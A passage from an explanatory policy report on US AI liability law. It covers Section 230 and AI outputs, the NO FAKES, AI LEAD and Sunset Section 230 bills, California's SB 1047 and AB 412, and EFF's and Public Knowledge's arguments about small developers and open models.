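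Congress could also pass a much narrower provision than S. 1993, such as one stating that Section 230 does not protect a developer whose tool supplied the unlawful part of an output. This would put the distinction EFF itself draws into the statute. EFF says that drafting would be hard but does not discuss such a provision. EFF seems right about the difficulty, because AI tools can create false claims by merging accurate pages, and a drafter would have to decide whether combining two true statements counts as supplying the unlawful part.

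### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would get around Section 230 without amending it. The bill would give every individual a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Because Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, a service could not use it as a defence against claims under that right. A federal right would also make the appeals courts' disagreement over state-law likeness claims much less important in suits over replicas.

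Legislators have published four versions of the bill since 2023. EFF objected most strongly to the 2025 version, which extended liability from replicas to the tools that make them. EFF wrote that anyone who made, marketed or hosted such a tool could be liable. The bill covered only tools designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas, or with limited commercial use for anything else, which would seem to exclude a general image generator. EFF thought these limits would do little to reassure developers because a bare allegation could be enough to force a tool offline.

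The 2025 text also required services to remove a replica after receiving a notice and to keep further copies from appearing. EFF's one-page brief, *NO FAKES Act*, points out that platforms had to take down "all instances" of the material and predicts that they would adopt filters like those they use for copyright. EFF's 2025 post describes how copyright filters confuse two musicians' performances of the same public-domain piece. Filtering replicas would be harder, since a news report about a deepfake may show the same few seconds as the deepfake itself.

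EFF also worried about the provision on anonymity. A person who claimed that someone had replicated them could get a subpoena from a court clerk, without a judge's review or any proof, to make the service identify the user. EFF said people already use a similar copyright procedure to unmask their critics.

Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a revised version of the NO FAKES Act (S. 4591) with colleagues in May 2026. It addresses one long-standing criticism by letting users contest a removal. According to the law firm Manatt's summary, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, users must send a statement under penalty of perjury with a notarised signature, give their address, telephone number and email, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service may restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant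 sues. A user who knowingly misrepresents the facts owes $25,000 or the actual damages plus fees, whichever is greater. The bill also excludes certain non-commercial activities of libraries, archives and educational institutions.

This procedure would help a film studio's legal department more than an anonymous satirist, who would have to reveal their identity to the person they mocked. Two weeks is a long time for a political joke to be offline just before an election. The service also would not have to restore anything, because the bill refers to a provider that "opts to" do so.

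In June 2026, EFF and nine other groups asked the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill. The groups included Public Knowledge, which would give AI companies less Section 230 protection than EFF would. EFF's post about the letter objected that the bill does not protect a platform's judgement about whether something is satire, parody, commentary or news, and that a platform that guesses wrong faces penalties of up to $750,000 per work. If a platform's lawyers are 99% sure that a satirical video with a politician's cloned voice is lawful, there is still a 1% chance that they are wrong. At the maximum penalty, that risk costs the platform $7,500 on average, which is more than most videos earn, so the platform saves money by deleting the video.

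EFF also warned that people could lose control of their faces, because they could license or transfer the new right. It quoted the coalition's examples of a background actor who signs a release on set and someone who clicks through a platform's terms of service. Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* reports some protection against this in the 2026 text, which requires a licence to be in writing, describe the intended uses specifically, and last no more than ten years while the person is alive. A vague clause in a website's terms would have trouble meeting the requirement to be specific, but a film studio could draft one that meets it. Ten years is also a large part of an actor's career.

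The bill's supporters can point to a real gap in protection. When a user posts a fake video of someone endorsing a scam, Section 230 generally protects the platform, and the scammer may be anonymous or abroad. Senator Marsha Blackburn said in her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) that AI should not give "scammers and online predators a free pass" to exploit a person's voice and likeness. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) shows that the recording industry also backs the bill. EFF accepts that deceptive replicas cause harm and that Congress may consider targeted fixes where existing law falls short, but its brief does not propose one. EFF would also have preferred Congress to wait for the effects of the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law on intimate images, before regulating other replicas.

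The Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Cruz again objected, although the bill had now been through committee and he had voted for it there. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico, reports that he questioned whether the bill might apply to satire from sites like The Onion or the AI images that President Trump shares. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz's objection blocked passage by unanimous consent, but the Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure.

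### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley has since tried another approach with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. A business that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

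Supporters expect the prospect of lawsuits to make companies test and redesign chatbots before release. The Tech Justice Law Project, which has represented families in wrongful death suits over chatbots, argues that product liability makes companies consider safety throughout development instead of only after something goes wrong. Hawley compares a chatbot to a toy car. If a toy car breaks and injures a child, the parents can sue the maker. The bill would leave design to the companies and not require particular safety measures.

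The AI LEAD Act would create a new kind of claim, whereas S. 1993 would have removed a defence to existing ones. The difference matters most when a chatbot's behaviour is harmful but each sentence it writes is lawful. For example, a family might allege that a company designed its chatbot to keep a distressed teenager talking and gave no warning of the risk. Removing Section 230 protection would not by itself give the family a claim, but a product liability statute could. A developer might still raise Section 230 as a defence if the only alleged defect was that the chatbot passed on another person's words.

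EFF opposes the CHATBOT Act, another bill about young people's use of chatbots, because it would make AI companies build federally prescribed parental controls, not because of any effect on immunity.

### Repealing Section 230 altogether

Other bills would end Section 230 for every online service. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal it two years after enactment. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the bill with Durbin and eight other senators in December 2025. A House bill, the Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act, would end Section 230 much sooner. Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* quotes the bill's provision that the law "shall have no force or effect after December 31, 2026."

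The sponsors want nearly opposite results. Durbin complains that companies leave up material that exploits children, while Representative Hageman's office presents the House bill as a response to companies that silence people for their views. Hageman hopes an expiry date will force Congress to keep reviewing the law. If EFF reads the current law correctly, repeal would change little about AI companies' liability for fabricated content. But they would lose their protection when a tool polishes a user's accusation or repeats a newspaper's mistake.

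EFF opposes repeal because, as it argued on the law's 30th anniversary, services would delete lawful posts. It also rejected notice and takedown as a replacement because people already abuse the copyright version to remove legitimate speech. EFF's Greene (2026) added in *Weakening Section 230 Would Chill Online Speech* that AI moderation would not solve the problem, since no AI can identify all defamation or harassment. He may underrate how well current models interpret context, but even a better model could not determine from a post alone whether a factual claim in it, such as that the city fined a plumber, is true.

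In the anniversary post, EFF conceded that Section 230 may leave victims without a legal remedy "in some narrow situations" and that Congress should consider proposals aimed at those gaps, but said Congress was not making those criticisms. That claim is hard to reconcile with *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), in which Senator Dick Durbin's office describes repeal as a way to let people harmed online take companies to court.

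## What does EFF say liability does to open models and small developers?

EFF also opposes many new legal duties for AI developers because it expects those duties to concentrate control of AI in the largest companies. It reasons that keeping records, hiring lawyers and answering a complaint can cost about as much for a developer with a hundred users as for one with a hundred million. Google can easily pay these costs, but a three-person company may not be able to, and a volunteer who publishes a model for free has no revenue to pay with. Some small developers would therefore quit, and others would never start.

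EFF makes this argument in separate documents about licensing, safety duties and copyright disclosure. Its February 2026 paper on Section 230 does not mention costs, small developers or open models, which are models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Applying the argument to Section 230 protection for AI outputs is therefore an inference, though a modest one, because EFF has said much the same about platforms that host users' posts. In 2024 it published a post by Cory Doctorow titled *Wanna Make Big Tech Monopolies Even Worse? Kill Section 230*.

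### Licences and training data

EFF's *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 briefing for Congress, recommends regulating particular uses of AI, such as automated decisions about jobs and housing, rather than the technology itself. EFF warned that a federal commission that could license developers would "likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech." It also opposed compulsory payment for training data, since even a fraction of a penny per image adds up when a model trains on billions of them. At a tenth of a cent each, two billion images would cost $2 million before training began.

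In the same briefing, EFF supported open-source AI. It argued that sharing models builds expertise outside the major corporations, which gives policymakers more independent experts to consult, and that closed systems are harder to audit.

In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, EFF again opposed "AI licensing schemes", this time meaning copyright licences for training data, which it feared only the highest bidders could afford. It also wanted the government to favour open-source tools in its own purchasing. Permits and copyright licences both make it more expensive to enter the market, but neither makes a developer liable for a model's output.

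### SB 1047 and later users

SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by powerful AI models, came closer to that kind of liability. In a March 2024 letter, EFF (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators removed everything except CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give smaller developers an alternative to big companies' machines. EFF thought the rest was so vague that only "those corporations with the most money" could work under it. For example, the bill did not define "unsafe behavior". EFF also read the bill as imposing criminal penalties on developers who judged a model safe and turned out to be wrong.

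The letter's most relevant point for open models is that developers can try to make a model safe before release but cannot control what people later do with it. EFF borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A phishing email is usually an ordinary email asking someone to click a link, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails.

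Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill by then covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and expensive modifications of them, so most small developers would not have been covered. Newsom objected that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of EFF's concern. A year later he signed a different AI safety law that kept a plan for CalCompute. Legislators had dropped liability provisions from that law and weakened it after tech industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025), *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

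### AB 412 and people who modify models

EFF made the small-developer argument most directly against AB 412, a California bill on the copyrighted works used to train AI. Mullin (2025), writing for EFF in *California's A.B. 412*, called the bill's disclosure requirement an "impossible standard". EFF (2026) explained why in a letter of 1 June 2026: nobody can run a mass automated search of the Copyright Office's records, some registrations cover whole groups of photographs or newspapers with little detail about each item, and an owner may register a work after the developer has searched.

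The version EFF criticised exempted universities and governments but not other non-commercial work, so it would have applied to "independent developers tweaking existing models". EFF predicted that it would entrench the larger companies, which could at least attempt to comply.

Legislators changed much of this within two weeks. *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 11 June version, describes a duty to answer copyright owners who ask whether a developer used their work, which replaced the duty to keep a list in advance. The bill now covered only models in commercial use or released for "reasonably foreseeable commercial use", and it exempted those trained entirely on freely available datasets. Someone who substantially modified an open model could still have been covered if businesses were likely to use the result. But developers had to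 search only the records they maintained, so that person would probably have had to check only the data they had added.

The penalties could still have frightened a developer working alone. Developers had 30 days to answer, and each further day counted as a separate violation with a penalty of at least $1,000, so an answer two months late could have cost $60,000. The bill's author agreed to let developers correct a violation within 30 days of a warning, which would have helped those who saw the warning. Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) pointed out that, under an earlier version of the bill, even a start-up that had tried in good faith to comply might run out of money long before the court reached a decision.

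The committee's analysis also shows that high legal costs exclude small plaintiffs as well as small defendants. Without disclosure, an artist would have to sue to find out whether a developer had used a particular work, and the committee thought a lawsuit was "simply out of the question for many artists."

EFF and Public Knowledge still opposed AB 412 after the June amendments. On 13 August 2026 the bill stalled in another committee, California Senate Appropriations, whose *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) lists it as "held". The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so the bill died in committee.

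### What early dismissal saves

Section 230 reduces a different fixed cost, the cost of defending a lawsuit. Cistulli's *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, a law student's article on start-ups, cites 2019 estimates from the start-up advocacy group Engine. A motion to dismiss cost $15,000 to $80,000. An early motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide without a trial, cost $30,000 to $150,000. Taking a case through the exchange of evidence to trial cost $100,000 to more than $500,000.

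Suppose a customer falsely writes that the city fined a plumber, a two-person company's tool corrects the spelling, and the plumber sues the company. If Section 230 ends the case at the first motion, the company loses perhaps $40,000. Otherwise, it could spend half a million dollars to win. American defendants usually pay their own lawyers even when they win, so the company might sensibly pay the plumber $50,000 to drop the case, although it did nothing wrong.

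AI developers get less of this benefit than forums do. A judge can dismiss a case at the start only if the complaint shows that somebody else supplied the unlawful content. A plaintiff who plausibly alleges that the AI tool wrote that content will usually get past this stage, as the victims did in Bouck v. Meta. EFF reads Section 230 as not covering fabricated statements, and most defamation suits against AI companies allege fabrication. Quinn Emanuel observed that many chatbot suits do not depend on Section 230.

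The Ninth Circuit reduced the benefit further on 10 August 2026. Meta and TikTok, which face more than 3,000 suits, wanted to appeal a trial judge's refusal to dismiss claims under Section 230. Defendants normally cannot appeal until final judgment, but courts make an exception for some immunities from suit, because an appeal after trial comes too late to spare the defendant the trial. The judges held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, so the exception does not apply.

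Meta relied on Section 230's words "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought Congress had used overlapping phrases as a "belt and suspenders approach" and had not meant the first to create an immunity from suit. In Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, Mike Masnick cites Section 230 legal historian Jeff Kosseff, who says Nguyen got the history wrong and that Congress added the sentence to block litigation.

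A trial judge in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss a case at the first motion, at the same cost as before, so Masnick's headline that the court removed "the part that actually mattered" goes too far. If the judge wrongly refuses to dismiss, however, the defendant can no longer appeal before the expensive stages begin, unless the judge agrees to send the question to the appeals court. Few two-person companies could have paid for such an appeal, but they could rely on precedents from appeals that Meta or Google paid for. Those precedents will now take longer to arrive.

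### Why open models are a separate case

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers receives every prompt. It can keep logs, block certain requests and change the model after a complaint. The developer of an open model gives up that control on release. Other people run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't see the prompts or outputs. They can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

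Suppose a volunteer publishes an open model, a website listing local tradespeople modifies it, and the website's chatbot generates the false claim that the plumber was fined. EFF's February paper does not address cases where one party trains a model and another modifies and runs it. Under the material contribution test, the website has the weaker claim to protection because it chose the model, altered it and showed the answer to readers. The volunteer's share of responsibility is harder to judge because the error may come from the original training or from the website's changes, and the volunteer has no logs that would help show which.

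Section 230 might not apply to the volunteer. It protects providers and users of services that let many people reach a server, and uploading a file for others to run on their laptops may not count as providing one. The volunteer would then rely on ordinary defamation law, which could be enough protection, because the plumber would have to prove that the volunteer, and not just the website, published the sentence and was at fault. Narrowing Section 230 could therefore matter more to small businesses that run open models than to the people who release them.

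EFF's point about control in the SB 1047 letter supports the volunteer, as does its objection to toolmaker liability in the 2025 NO FAKES Act. But the volunteer chose to give up control, and a developer who cannot fix a model later has more reason to test it first. EFF said in 2023 that there is "no inherent danger to open source AI," which does not address this objection. Public Knowledge defends openness more carefully. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024) told a federal agency to ask how much risk an open model adds beyond the risk from closed models and software such as Photoshop.

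### Who pays if the developer does not

Public Knowledge generally objects to liability shields because they leave the people harmed to bear the loss. If the plumber loses contracts over an invented fine and cannot sue, the plumber absorbs that loss even though the developer made the mistake. The group concedes that shields can promote competition, but its restaurant comparison suggests it does not think this justifies letting small companies harm people.

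The objection is weaker against EFF's position than against a general immunity for AI. EFF would let people sue developers over their models' fabrications, and where it thinks Section 230 applies, there is usually someone else to sue, such as the customer who typed the lie. But suing that customer may not help if they are anonymous or have no money.

Public Knowledge also said it would reconsider if the benefits of language models became apparent and frivolous litigation seemed to be holding the models back. At the time, its author still saw ChatGPT as mostly "a fun toy". The benefits are much clearer now, but there is little evidence on whether litigation is holding the models back. EFF's letters give no figures for developers who quit or never started. Cistulli predicts that narrower protection would drive out start-ups, but bases this on Engine's cost estimates and other commentators'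 arguments, not on data about companies that faced more liability.

The best-known suits over AI outputs have mostly targeted Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have the money to pay a judgment. A volunteer with no assets is a poor target, although threats and quiet settlements would rarely become public. Litigation also costs little compared with building a leading model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites an estimate of $63 million for training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, and a $500,000 lawsuit is less than 1% of that. The fixed-cost argument is much stronger for someone who adapts an existing open model for a few thousand dollars, because one lawsuit could cost a hundred times as much as the project.

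Some proposals try to protect small developers without giving everyone immunity. Cistulli would scale duties to a company's capacity and how risky its system is, and let start-ups experiment under supervision. This would lower the fixed cost, but the plumber loses just as much when the developer is small, and one person's open model can reach millions of users.

In 2024 Public Knowledge proposed treating open and closed models differently. Its proposal would hold AI developers to a higher standard than ordinary software makers, whose licences commonly disclaim liability, and developers of closed models to a higher standard still. An open model that passed safety testing and certification would get lenient treatment, much like traditional software. Certification would be optional, but developers who skipped it would be strictly liable (liable even without fault) for reasonably foreseeable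 harms.

Public Knowledge wanted this system to encourage open models, but testing also has a fixed cost. A company could pay for a certificate, but a volunteer who could not would face stricter liability than under ordinary negligence law. For that volunteer, the optional certificate would work much like the licence EFF opposed in 2023. The proposal also leaves unclear whether a certificate would still cover a model that someone else has modified.
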